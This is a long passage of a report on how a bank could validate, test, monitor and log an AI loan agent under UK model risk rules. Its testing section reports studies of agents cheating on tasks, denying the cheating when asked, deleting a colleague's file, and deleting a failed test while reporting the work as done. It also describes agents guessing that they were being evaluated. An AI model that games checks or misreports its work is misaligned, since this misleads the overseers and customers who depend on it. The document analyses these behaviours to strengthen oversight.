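The loan agent meets only part of SS1/23's section on bought models. The PRA expects a bank to satisfy itself that the supplier's model has been validated to the bank's own standards, and to verify that the supplier's data and assumptions are relevant. A bank can do little of either with a general-purpose language model. The PRA also expects the bank to validate its own use of the product and to monitor the results using its own outcomes. This is quite feasible, and most of the evidence will have to come from this work.

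The old scorecard can help the bank check the agent. The PRA notes that a bank may use a decommissioned model as a challenger, a second model run for comparison. The bank could run each application through both and have underwriters examine the disagreements. If the agent approves 70 self-employed applicants in a week whom the scorecard would have refused, the underwriters should read those files, though the scorecard may be the one that is wrong.

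The banking group might prefer to validate the agent once for both of its banks. SS1/23 lets a subsidiary use its parent group's validation if the group's standards match the PRA's, the data suit the subsidiary's purpose, and the work is rigorous enough for the subsidiary's own risk. But a footnote defines the parent group as a UK group, so the euro-area sister bank's work probably would not qualify by itself. A test on payslips from the sister bank's country would also be of limited use in Leeds.

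### Where validation breaks down

Under SS1/23, validators should have no part in developing the model and no stake in its approval. They check whether its design is sound, whether the bank has implemented it correctly, and whether it keeps performing as intended.

Implementation checks also work well for an agent. A validator can confirm that the loan agent runs the approved version, cannot lend more than £5,000 and calls the credit bureau before it decides. The affordability calculation is ordinary code, so validators can compare its answers with ones worked out by hand. This gives the bank a reason to leave as much of the decision as possible to fixed code. If the agent only extracts income and spending from the documents, and a fixed formula turns those figures into a decision, validators can check the formula with their existing methods and concentrate on the extraction.

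The method does not work for reviewing an agent's design. A validator can rebuild a credit scorecard from its sample and ask why 10 years at one address earns 12 points, but nobody, including the supplier, can do the equivalent for a language model with billions of parameters.

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables, one for challenger and UK-focused banks, one for global banks and one for insurers. According to the summary published in February (Bank of England, 2026), several participants expected the traditional approach to validation to become unsustainable in its current form as generative AI and agents spread. They considered its emphasis on how inputs map to outputs untenable, or not fully effective, for increasingly complex models. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of the wider system. The summary also describes the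 rise of agents as a challenge to keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who reviews each output.

These views came from regulated firms, which have an interest in lighter validation, and the Bank reported them without endorsing them. But the participants did not ask the PRA to scrap SS1/23. Several called it pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Their technical point also seems right. But if validators give up on examining the inner workings, they have to rely almost entirely on outcome tests. How much they can learn from those tests depends on the tests' size and design, which the next section covers.

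On 20 and 22 October 2025, the PRA discussed AI and SS1/23 with chief risk officers from 21 firms (PRA, 2025). The slides, the Bank of England's *MRM AI and ML Governance Review 2025* (2025), warned that opaque AI models bring more uncertainty than traditional ones and suggested that boards set their risk appetite before deployment. The PRA also asked the firms whether frameworks under SS1/23 were sufficient. In its amendment of April 2026, the PRA did not address that question and only clarified that the expectations are not conditions for permission to use internal capital models (PRA, *Appendices to LIAF01/26*, 2026).

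The Mills Review says more directly that checks made at a single point in time deal badly with opacity and drift. A launch review of a scorecard can be thorough because the validators see the whole mechanism, and it stays useful because the mechanism doesn't change. Neither condition holds for the loan agent, so a launch review of it would be less thorough and would become less useful over time.

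### Monitoring a decision that contains no forecast

A scorecard makes a prediction that the bank can check. If it predicts that 3% of 1,000 new borrowers will default within a year and 6% do, the scorecard is underestimating risk. The loan agent only approves or declines applications. If 60 of its 1,000 borrowers default, the bank has no forecast from the agent to compare that rate with.

The bank can keep running the old scorecard, which still gives a forecast for every approved applicant. This is better than asking the agent for a probability, because a language model can produce a plausible percentage with little basis. The bank can also make the agent record figures that staff can verify within days, such as monthly income, instead of waiting a year for defaults. The PRA expects banks to set performance thresholds and analyse the causes when a model breaches them. For the loan agent,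 the bank might set a threshold of 2% wrong income figures among self-employed applicants and send their applications to staff if the agent breaches it.

### When the supplier changes the model

Under SS1/23, a bank's policies should define what counts as a material change and set out who reviews, validates and approves it. This is easy to do for a scorecard, because the bank makes the changes itself and may go a year or more between them.

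An agent changes too often for that. Suppose the bank edits the loan agent's prompt twice a month, alters a tool once a month and adopts a new version of the language model three times a year. That makes 39 changes a year. If a full validation takes one team eight weeks, the bank would need 312 weeks of validation work every year, or six teams working without a break. It has to match the check to the change. The PRA has not published a scale for agents, but a sensible one might look like this:

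| Change to the loan agent | Check before it goes live |
|---|---|
| Wording of a letter | The model owner approves it and staff read a sample |
| Instruction on what counts as income | The bank reruns stored applications and a validator reviews the differences by type of applicant |
| New data format at the credit bureau | Engineers test the connection and compare figures on stored cases |
| New version of the language model | Validators repeat the main tests and run both versions side by side |
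| New power, such as lending up to £10,000 | The bank treats it as a new model, with a new tier, purpose and approval |

A change to the income instruction looks minor and takes an engineer a minute, but it may affect more borrowers than a new version of the language model would. A bank that measured changes by lines of code would approve it with little scrutiny.

Suppliers sometimes change a model without notice. The bank's best protection is a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version of the model and requires the supplier to warn it before altering or withdrawing that version. Negotiating such a contract may be slow. Participants in the Bank of England roundtables complained that AI providers' uneven knowledge of the rules for financial firms delayed negotiations, and several suggested that the Bank of England could bring the two industries together to agree on minimum standards for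 suppliers. Even a good contract only delays the change, because suppliers eventually retire old versions.

The bank can also test for changes itself. It could store 500 past applications for which experienced underwriters have agreed on the right decision, and run them through the agent every night. If about five decisions normally differ from one night to the next, a night with 40 differences is a strong sign that something has changed, even if the supplier has announced nothing. The test will not show which part changed, but the bank can hold back new decisions until engineers find out. The dated results would also let the bank show when a fault began and identify which borrowers to contact.

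The total from the nightly test, like an overall approval rate, can hide errors in a small group, so a night without an alarm does not prove that nothing changed. The bank should include the hardest cases for the agent in the test set and regularly replace some of the files, so that engineers do not end up tuning the agent to the same 500.

### Agents that call other agents

The loan agent might hand identity checks to a second agent run by another company, and that agent might ask a third to look for signs of fraud. In SS1/23, the PRA expects the model inventory to show direct and indirect dependencies between models, and it recognises that overall risk grows with the number of connected models.

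Chains of conventional models usually pass numbers with a fixed meaning. A fraud score of 0.8 means the same thing until somebody rebuilds the model. Agents may pass free text, and "identity broadly consistent" could mean that the documents match or that one of them was unreadable. Two agents can each pass validation but fail when used together if validators never tested them with each other's messages. The bank can reduce this risk by requiring fixed answers ("match", "no match", "could not check") and by testing the whole chain.

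A second agent is also a weaker check than it looks if both agents run on the same language model. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of bank statement, the checking agent may well make the same mistake and confirm the error. An inventory that lists the underlying model for every agent would at least show which agents share one.

### The US and Singapore

US regulators have taken agents out of their guidance on models. The standard text since 2011 was SR 11-7, which participants in the Bank of England's roundtables were still citing in late 2025. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A footnote in the new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, excludes generative and agentic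 AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", while traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI remain in scope. If a US bank replaced its scorecard with the loan agent, the guidance would therefore no longer cover the same lending decision.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists a narrower definition of "model" among the main changes in SR 26-2. A model must produce quantitative estimates, so many uses of language models would have fallen outside the guidance even without the footnote. The guidance is also less strict than its UK counterpart. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it, although the agencies can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

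The footnote that excludes agents also directs banks to their own risk management and governance practices for tools that the guidance does not cover. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the agencies left agents out because the technology was moving too fast for a fixed framework, and that the footnote does not excuse banks from acting. Parts of SR 26-2 would suit an agent fairly well. For example, the Federal Reserve describes limiting a model's use or monitoring it more closely when a bank urgently needs it before validation is complete. A bank whose supplier withdraws a version at short notice could do the same with the replacement.

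The OCC filled some of the gap on 4 November with its framework for examiners, which refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to the system's consequences, its rate of change and its reliance on continuously updated models. The framework sets no requirements for banks. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies that left agents out. Guidance on suppliers was also still a proposal in November, when the agencies extended the comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*,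 2026).

In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published draft guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. The draft explicitly covered generative AI and agents as well as older forms of AI, which avoids the argument about what counts as a model. An institution would list its uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Rating reliance addresses the weakness in the PRA's tiers, because a bank relies more on an agent that decides alone than on one that only prepares drafts. The institution would then apply controls throughout the system's life, including testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management. The consultation ran until the end of January 2026, and the draft allowed 12 months to adapt once the guidelines were final.

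The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) says countries increasingly differ in how they govern model and AI risk. A group with banks in London, New York and Singapore could build one file for the loan agent to satisfy the most demanding of the three supervisors, but it would have to explain to each of them why it built the file that way.

### Stretch the framework or use other controls?

One position is that a bank should extend model risk management to the whole agent. The bank already has the inventory, the independent reviewers and the reports to the board, and would take years to build an equally good separate system. The income error might come from the language model, the prompt or the way a tool labels transactions, so a validator who examined only the language model could miss it. Also, if the model team examines scorecards but not agents, a lending department in a hurry has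 a reason to build an agent to avoid review.

The opposing position is that model risk management concerns the quality of estimates, and many agent failures don't involve estimates. An agent might send a bank statement to the wrong customer, pay out a loan twice or obey an instruction hidden in a document. Experts in access controls, cybersecurity and payment systems know more about preventing these failures than statisticians do. Capacity is also a problem. Participants in the Bank of England roundtables described cautious risk functions and a shortage of AI skills, both of which may already delay deployment. If validators also had to review every agent that sorts emails, they would have less time for the ones that lend money. A signed validation report might also reassure the board about an agent that had changed since the validators reviewed it.

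A UK bank within SS1/23 cannot easily exclude the language model from these checks, because the PRA applies the principles regardless of technology. But it can choose how to treat the prompts, tools and permissions around the model. The case for examining the whole system, with security and payments specialists on the validation team, seems stronger for an agent that makes decisions about customers or moves money. Agents that do minor internal work could go into a low tier with a light check, which the PRA's principle of proportionality allows. Insurers and smaller banks outside SS1/23 have more freedom, but they would still need someone independent to ask the same questions.

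An honest validator would approve the loan agent only with conditions. The approval might cover one dated version, English-language documents and salaried applicants. Staff would handle all self-employed applicants until the bank has better tests. The approval might also cap daily lending, and lapse after six months or when the language model changes. The bank could record these restrictions under Principle 5. The validation report would also have to state that nobody at the bank has examined how the language model reads a bank statement. A validator who wrote the equivalent about a scorecard would normally recommend that the bank reject it.

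## How much can testing show about an agent?

Suppose the banking group tests its loan agent on 3,000 past applications, after its underwriters have agreed on the right decision for each, and the agent gets every one right. The group could still be wrongly refusing 20 people a month.

### What a clean test leaves open

If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. An agent that fails in a share p of cases has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing all n runs without a failure. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

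For 3,000 clean runs the limit is 0.1%, or 20 wrong refusals a month among 20,000 applications. The true figure may be much lower, but this test cannot show it. To lower the limit to one wrong refusal a month, the group would need about 60,000 clean runs, equal to three months of applications. One failure among those 60,000 would raise the limit to about 1.6 a month.

The limit applies to applicants as a whole. If a tenth of the test files came from self-employed people, only 300 of the clean runs involved them, so the limit for that group is 1%. If they are also a tenth of real applicants, all 20 possible errors could be in their applications.

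The bank also needs to know the right answer for each file. If two underwriters each spent 15 minutes on every file, checking 60,000 files would take 30,000 hours, or roughly 19 years of one person's working time. If they get 1% of the files wrong, the bank can't use their answers to demonstrate a failure rate of 0.1%. Published tests contain errors too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The bank could cheaply generate artificial applications with known answers, but these would be less like real ones.

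The formula also assumes that runs are independent. If the 3,000 files are 300 applications in ten lightly edited versions each, the agent will probably treat all versions of an application alike. The test then provides little more evidence than 300 independent runs would, which is consistent with up to 200 errors a month.

Live runs can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that could see a record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The loan agent would face this risk only if it could read notes from earlier runs, in which case the bank should test it with those notes available.

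### Errors over 30 steps

If each of the loan agent's 30 steps is right 99.9% of the time, about 3% of runs, or roughly 590 applications a month, contain an error. To have no more than 20 such applications a month, the group needs each step to be right about 99.997% of the time.

This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects itself. None of these is true of real agents. Errors bunch together because later steps rely on earlier ones. At 0.1% per step, the group would see about 600 wrong steps a month. If they came in bunches of five, they would affect about 120 applications instead of 590, but each of those applications would have about five wrong steps. An agent may also notice that two figures disagree and go back to the document, which reduces the number of errors.

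Differences in difficulty between steps probably matter most to the bank. A 30-step run is also error-free 97% of the time if 28 steps are always right and two hard ones are each right 98.5% of the time. The bank could then fix those two steps, for example by having ordinary code check the income figure, but it will only find them if it records the result of each step as well as the final decision.

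### Success on average and success every time

A supplier that reports 90% success may be describing either of two different agents. The first always gets the same 90% of files right and the remaining 10% wrong. The second has a 90% chance of getting any file right, so it might refuse a loan application on Monday and approve the same application on Tuesday.

Running each task several times can distinguish an agent that always fails the same 10% of tasks from one that has a 10% chance of failing any task. Researchers use a measure called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. With eight attempts, the first agent scores 90% and the second 0.9^8, or about 43%. The first is easier for a bank to manage if the bank can identify the difficult tasks and send them to staff. It may also be less fair, because its failures affect the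 same kind of customer every time.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two tests. Across 24 months of model releases, they found that accuracy improved greatly but reliability only slightly, and even recent models often failed tasks that they could sometimes solve. Where the supplier allowed it, they set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero, but results still varied. This gives banks reason to doubt a supplier's promise that this setting will make its agent repeatable.

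### How agents score on banking tasks

No published test of agents closely matches the loan agent's job. The closest is *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), which tested four current models on 50 simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts at each task. The tasks include credit analysis, payments and loan servicing. In half of them, the agent also deals with a simulated colleague who answers questions, approves payments and changes instructions. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every requirement.

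| Model | Average success, working alone | All eight attempts succeed | Average success, with a colleague | All eight attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 24% | 44.0% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |

Opus and Gemini have similar average success rates when working alone, but Opus succeeded on all eight attempts at six of the 25 tasks, while Gemini did so on none. If Opus had the same 42% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed eight times in a row. Its failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, which a bank might be able to avoid giving it. The choice of measure can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Grok, working with a colleague, solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once, so a salesperson could truthfully say that it solved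 88% of them.

The individual errors would worry a lender more than the averages. In one task, the models charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts, and all four models made this error. In another, the models paid three business partners the correct total of $40,000 in all 32 attempts but divided it wrongly in 15, so a check on the total would have missed those errors. On nine tasks that required approval for a payment, Gemini broke the requirement in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it paid. Grok, the weakest model on average when working alone, never broke it in the 67 attempts in which it paid.

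Rupawalla concludes that agents are not yet ready to run financial workflows unsupervised. Fifty invented tasks cannot establish that for every agent, especially one with a narrow job and fixed limits. Language models also helped to write the tasks, play the colleague and grade the results. But if a bank thinks its own agent is much better, it now has to explain why.

Scores on such tests go out of date quickly. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents in March on 97 banking tasks, which required finding the bank's rules in 698 documents and needed about 9.5 tool calls on average. The best agent succeeded on 25.5% of tasks at the first attempt, and none succeeded in all four attempts on more than 13.4%. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a later run of a test from the same family, with 51.3%. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, which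 tests financial analysts' research tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 led on 19 November with 69.5%. These figures help a bank choose a model, but it cannot use them as a failure rate for its loan agent, which has different tools, instructions and customers.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. The loan agent might mark an applicant's income as "verified" without opening the bank statements, because the next step only checks that the field is filled in. Researchers call this reward hacking.

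On 1 December, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly tracks how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Faisal describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

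With a spread that wide, the choice of model affects how far a bank can trust its agent, and the manager who approves the loan agent should be able to explain the choice. The tracker does not give the bank a cheating rate for lending. Its scenarios are not loan applications, and the bank's own instructions and checks will change the result, so the bank cannot take 0.8% of 20,000 and expect 160 cases a month. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents the bank from judging how closely they resemble its own work. The estimates are also rough: the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with a range of uncertainty from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private ones to AI developers.

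Telling the agent not to cheat may not solve the bank's problem. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tried this on 22 models doing cybersecurity tasks. Without a warning, 37% of successful attempts involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Strict instructions and a threat of failure cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

Asking the agent afterwards is no better. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all five models it tested on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI used a second AI model to read each agent's full record of reasoning and actions. This monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats its counts as minimums. A test of the loan agent should check the trace to confirm that the agent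 opened the statements.

### Test cases unlike real customers

A bank usually builds its tests from tidy files, but real applicants upload the wrong month's payslip, describe the same job in different ways or stop replying halfway through. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task five times without changing its meaning and found that many models did worse on some wordings, though the newest had improved a little. So an applicant who writes "I drive for a delivery app" may get a different result from one who writes "self-employed courier". The models in the study handled technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, fairly well.

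Simulated people are also easier to deal with than real ones. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, an agent moved money without asking the customer how to divide it, and the simulated colleague accepted this. High test scores may also not carry over to ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capability.

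The best reply is shadow running, in which the loan agent processes live applications alongside the existing system but its decisions have no effect. In one month, the UK bank would see how the agent handles 10,000 real applications. If underwriters examined only the cases where the agent and the old scorecard disagree, they would still miss those where both are wrong. A shadow agent also cannot write to applicants, so the bank would not learn how people respond to the agent's requests for documents.

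The bank needs a staged release for that, in which the agent decides a small share of applications and the bank raises the share only if the results stay within stated limits. At 1%, the agent would decide 100 applications a month, few enough for staff to check them all. If staff found no errors in a month, the 3/n rule says the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. That would mean three errors a month at that volume, or 30 if the bank then moved to 1,000 applications. After an error-free month at 1,000, there could again be up to 30 errors a month when the bank moved to 10,000. Three error-free months at each stage would cut that maximum to ten. These estimates apply only to the kinds of people the agent has served. If the bank begins with salaried applicants, it still has no live evidence about the self-employed.

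A staged release exposes some customers to an agent the bank is not yet sure about. That seems acceptable if the first loans are small and staff can correct a wrong refusal within a day or so. It is harder to defend if the bank has skipped shadow running and is using those customers to find basic faults.

### When the agent recognises a test

An agent that can tell it is in a test may behave differently outside it. There is some evidence from banking tasks, but not much. During the development of *Bank-World*, a Gemini model was about to correct an account with one credit of $204, but then reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one", and posted two smaller credits. The customer got the right amount either way. In another run, an agent described an email as "likely planted". Rupawalla removed some of the clues that gave the test away, and found speculation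 about an evaluator in both successful and unsuccessful runs of one task. This shows that agents sometimes guess they are in a test, but not that guessing makes them look safer than they are.

A bank can reduce the risk by using real file names, ordinary dates and tools that respond as they do in live use. Shadow running also helps because the applications are genuine, provided the agent does not get an odd reply when it tries to pay out a loan.

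The bank should also measure the same error in tests and in live use. If underwriters find wrong income figures in 1% of test files and 3% of live ones, something differs between the tests and live use, whether or not the agent recognised the test. Researchers have begun to collect live figures for programming agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of agents overstating their success in around 2% of them, and severe attempts to evade monitoring in about as many. One agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete.

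### When the agent changes after the test

Mills names outcome testing as one of the areas where AI adds to a firm's risks, especially if models change quickly and decisions depend on a complex supply chain. A new version of a model can behave very differently from the last. In the Gray Swan figures, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. This change was an improvement, but the next may not be. A bank that had tested one of these versions while running the other would have been wrong about its agent's cheating rate by a factor of more than three.

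Rerunning stored applications, as validators would, catches changes in the agent but not changes in the applicants, such as a new form of payslip or a wave of fraud. The bank must also monitor live results continuously to catch those, with thresholds set in advance and a fixed response when the agent crosses one. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot, and testing it repeatedly afterwards.

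The UK bank's threshold for wrong income figures among the self-employed is 2%. It receives about 250 of their applications a week, so it would act at six or more errors in a week. If the true error rate is 1%, chance alone will produce that many errors about twice a year, which is tolerable. If the rate rises to 5%, the bank will almost certainly know within a week, but if it rises only to 2%, the chance of six or more errors in any given week is only 38%. This assumes that a person or separate software checks all 250 figures.

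The bank should write down the response beside the threshold, for instance "If there are six errors in a week, all self-employed applications go to staff from the next morning". Otherwise, a manager under pressure to meet lending targets will be tempted to wait another week.

### Testing for fairness

The FCA's October examples cover testing results across different groups of customers, and for the loan agent there are three ways to do it.

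The bank can compare approval rates between two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d² applicants in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates and d is the gap between them.

| Approval rates to tell apart | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | about 390 |
| 50% and 45% | about 1,560 |
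| 50% and 48% | about 9,800 |

If the bank compares a small group with everyone else, it needs only about half as many applicants from that group as it would if the two groups were the same size. With 200 applicants a month from the small group, it would need about four months to detect a gap of five percentage points. It would probably never reliably detect a gap of two points, because the agent would change before enough people had applied. If the bank compares 20 groups at once, it should expect about one false alarm.

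A gap in approval rates between groups doesn't prove that the agent is unfair, since one group may have lower incomes. The bank learns more by comparing how often the agent refused people in each group whom underwriters would have approved. To tell a wrong-refusal rate of 2% from one of 4%, the bank needs about 1,140 such people in each group, and an underwriter's decision on every file.

The easiest method is to change one detail in a file and run it again. The bank could take 1,000 applications and replace a typically English name with a typically Nigerian one. Suppose 30 approvals turn into refusals and eight refusals turn into approvals. If the name made no difference, changes in each direction would be about equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 tests. The bank should also rerun the original files unchanged, because some decisions will change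 anyway. This test needs no information about real customers' ethnicity, which the bank probably does not hold. But it can only detect the effect of the detail the bank changed. Turning a salaried applicant into a self-employed one involves changing several fields, so the bank has to compare groups to test for the income error.

### Which claims tests can support

| Claim about the loan agent | Support from tests |
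|---|---|
| It cannot lend more than £5,000 | Strong, if fixed code enforces the limit and testers have tried to get round it |
| This version decides salaried applications correctly at least 99.9% of the time | Strong, after 3,000 clean, independent and representative runs |
| It treats a small group of customers as well as everyone else | Weak, until enough of them have applied |
| It does not take shortcuts | Weak, because testers can only look for the ones they have thought of |
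| It will do as well next year | Weak without monitoring, because the agent and the applicants will change |
| It will never make a particular serious mistake | None, unless something outside the model prevents it |
| It had good reasons to refuse a particular applicant in February | None, because that depends on what happened in that run |

The bank can strengthen a claim about its agent by stating the claim's limits. "The agent is 99.9% accurate" leaves out which applicants and which version were tested, and who judged the answers. The bank could instead report that the version released on 1 March made no wrong decisions on 3,000 applications from salaried people the previous year, judged against answers that two underwriters had agreed on. It could also report that the 95% upper limit on the agent's failure rate for such applications is therefore 0.1%. A regulator can check each part of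 this report and see that it does not cover the self-employed.

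## What records show what an agent did, and on whose authority?

The bank needs the trace of the run, not test results, to explain why the loan agent refused one particular applicant in February. Mills writes that regulators and consumers need to understand "what an agent did, on what authority ...". Banks already log many actions and results in some form, but authority is harder to record, especially when the agent belongs to the customer.

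### One refusal, field by field

On 9 February, a self-employed courier asks the UK bank for £3,000 over 24 months, which would cost about £140 a month to repay. The loan agent refuses four minutes later. A shortened trace might look like this:

| Field | Entry in the trace | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Application 4417, £3,000 over 24 months, sent by the applicant through the bank's website at 14:02 | What did the customer ask for? |
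| Versions | Version numbers of the language model, prompt, affordability code and each tool | Which agent made the decision? |
| Data read | The credit file as it stood that day; a bank statement file of four pages | What information was available? |
| Tool calls and results | Step 11: document reader returns three pages and no error message. Step 19: affordability code returns income £1,450, spending £1,388, surplus £62 | What happened at each step? |
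| Permission used | Refusing loans of up to £5,000 without staff review, which the head of retail lending allowed on 12 January | Who authorised this? |
| Human approval | None; the bank's policy did not require it | Did a person approve the decision? |
| Final act | The agent sets the application to "refused" at 14:06 | What changed? |
| Letter | Full text and time of sending; the reason given is insufficient income | What did the bank tell the customer? |

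The courier complains in May. The complaints team sees that at step 11 the document reader returned only three of the four pages. The missing page shows £420 a month from a second delivery app. With that income, the surplus would have been £482, enough to cover the repayments. The team can then search for all other runs in which the reader returned fewer pages than the file contained, and so find applicants who never complained.

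The trace does not show why the agent carried on with a page missing, whether the statement was genuine, or whether an underwriter would have made the loan. It also ends when the letter goes out. Mills calls for agents to have "outcome data", which covers both their actions and the results, so the bank should attach the outcome of the complaint to the trace.

If the loan agent uses one login with access to everything, the permission field has the same entry at every step and is no use to a reader. The bank needs to give the agent separate permissions for reading a credit file, refusing a loan and paying one out, and to record which one it used at each step. The bank should also record who granted each permission and when.

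### What the rules require a bank to keep

No FCA rule lists these fields. The general rule, in chapter 9 of the systems and controls part of the FCA's Handbook, requires a bank to keep orderly records of its business, including its services and transactions. The records must be sufficient for the regulator to monitor whether the bank has met its obligations, particularly to its clients. A good trace would help satisfy this rule, but a bank could argue that a shorter record is enough.

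The FCA's consumer credit rules are more specific about loans that a bank makes. For each loan, the bank needs a record showing that it assessed the customer's creditworthiness and that the assessment was reasonable. This rule protects people from unaffordable debt, so it does not cover a refusal like the courier's, and a person wrongly turned down has to rely on the general rule.

The sister bank in the euro area will also have to follow the EU AI Act, which treats assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring of the system in use. Article 12 prescribes minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, so lenders have to decide for themselves which fields to log.

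Article 19 requires the provider, broadly the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, to keep the logs. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control. If the model supplier keeps part of the record on its own servers, the bank should secure access to it by contract. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

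| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| UK consumer lending in general | No fixed number of years; FCA guidance is to keep records as long as they are relevant to their purpose |
| UK investment business under the rules known as MiFID | Usually five years |
| Complaints to a UK firm | Three years for most business, five for MiFID business |
| Logs of a high-risk system in the EU | Six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise; financial institutions keep them with their other regulatory records |

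Six months would be too short for the loan agent, because a bank that deleted the courier's trace after that time would no longer have it by 10 August. In the UK, a customer can generally take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service within six years of the event, or within three years of when they should have known they had cause to complain, if that is later. Six years is therefore a sensible starting point for how long to keep the core of the trace, though this is an inference from the complaint rules and no regulator has set it as a standard.

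### What the bank should delete

Six years of traces would cover 720,000 applications to the UK bank and about 21.6 million steps. The bank statements among them would show who pays union dues, gives to a mosque or buys medicine for a particular illness. Data protection law allows the bank to keep personal data only for as long as it is necessary for a stated purpose. People can also ask for deletion. The bank may refuse where the law requires it to keep the data or where it needs the data for a legal claim, but not because the data might be useful later.

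The bank can resolve much of this conflict by setting a different retention period for each field. It could keep the versions, permissions, tool calls, extracted figures, decision and letter for six years, but delete the full bank statements after, say, 18 months unless the applicant has complained. It could also give engineers a copy of the records with names and account numbers removed, since they rarely need to know whose payslip caused an error.

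Suppose the bank has deleted the statements and the courier complains after three years instead of three months. The trace would still show that the reader returned three pages out of four, but the bank could no longer read the missing page. If it had kept a hash of the file, it could check a copy from the courier. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. A match would prove that the copy was the file the agent received in February. A newly downloaded statement might not match even with the same transactions, because the issuing bank may have changed the format.

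A hash can reveal personal data too. Anyone who has the hash of a monthly income could hash every plausible income until one matched. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, storing that number separately, and deleting the number when it deletes the entry.

### Why a rerun is not a record

A bank that stores less can't rely on running the application again if somebody complains, because by May the courier's credit file has changed, and the agent may have changed too.

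Even an unchanged agent can vary from run to run, as Rabanser and colleagues found. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab investigated one cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. A supplier's computers process requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can alter the order in which the computers add numbers. Because computers round numbers, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the next word in the answer. After the researchers rewrote the software to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical. A bank that buys access to a supplier's model usually cannot make that change itself.

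A rerun is still useful as an experiment if the trace includes what each tool returned. The bank can feed those stored results to the February version, if that version is still available, and run the case 100 times. If the agent refuses 98 times, the refusal was typical of that agent. If it refuses 55 times, the courier was turned down more or less by chance, and a regulator would want to know that. The bank can then restore the missing page and run the case another 100 times. If almost all the refusals become approvals, the missing page very probably caused the original refusal.

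### Can the agent's own reasoning explain the decision?

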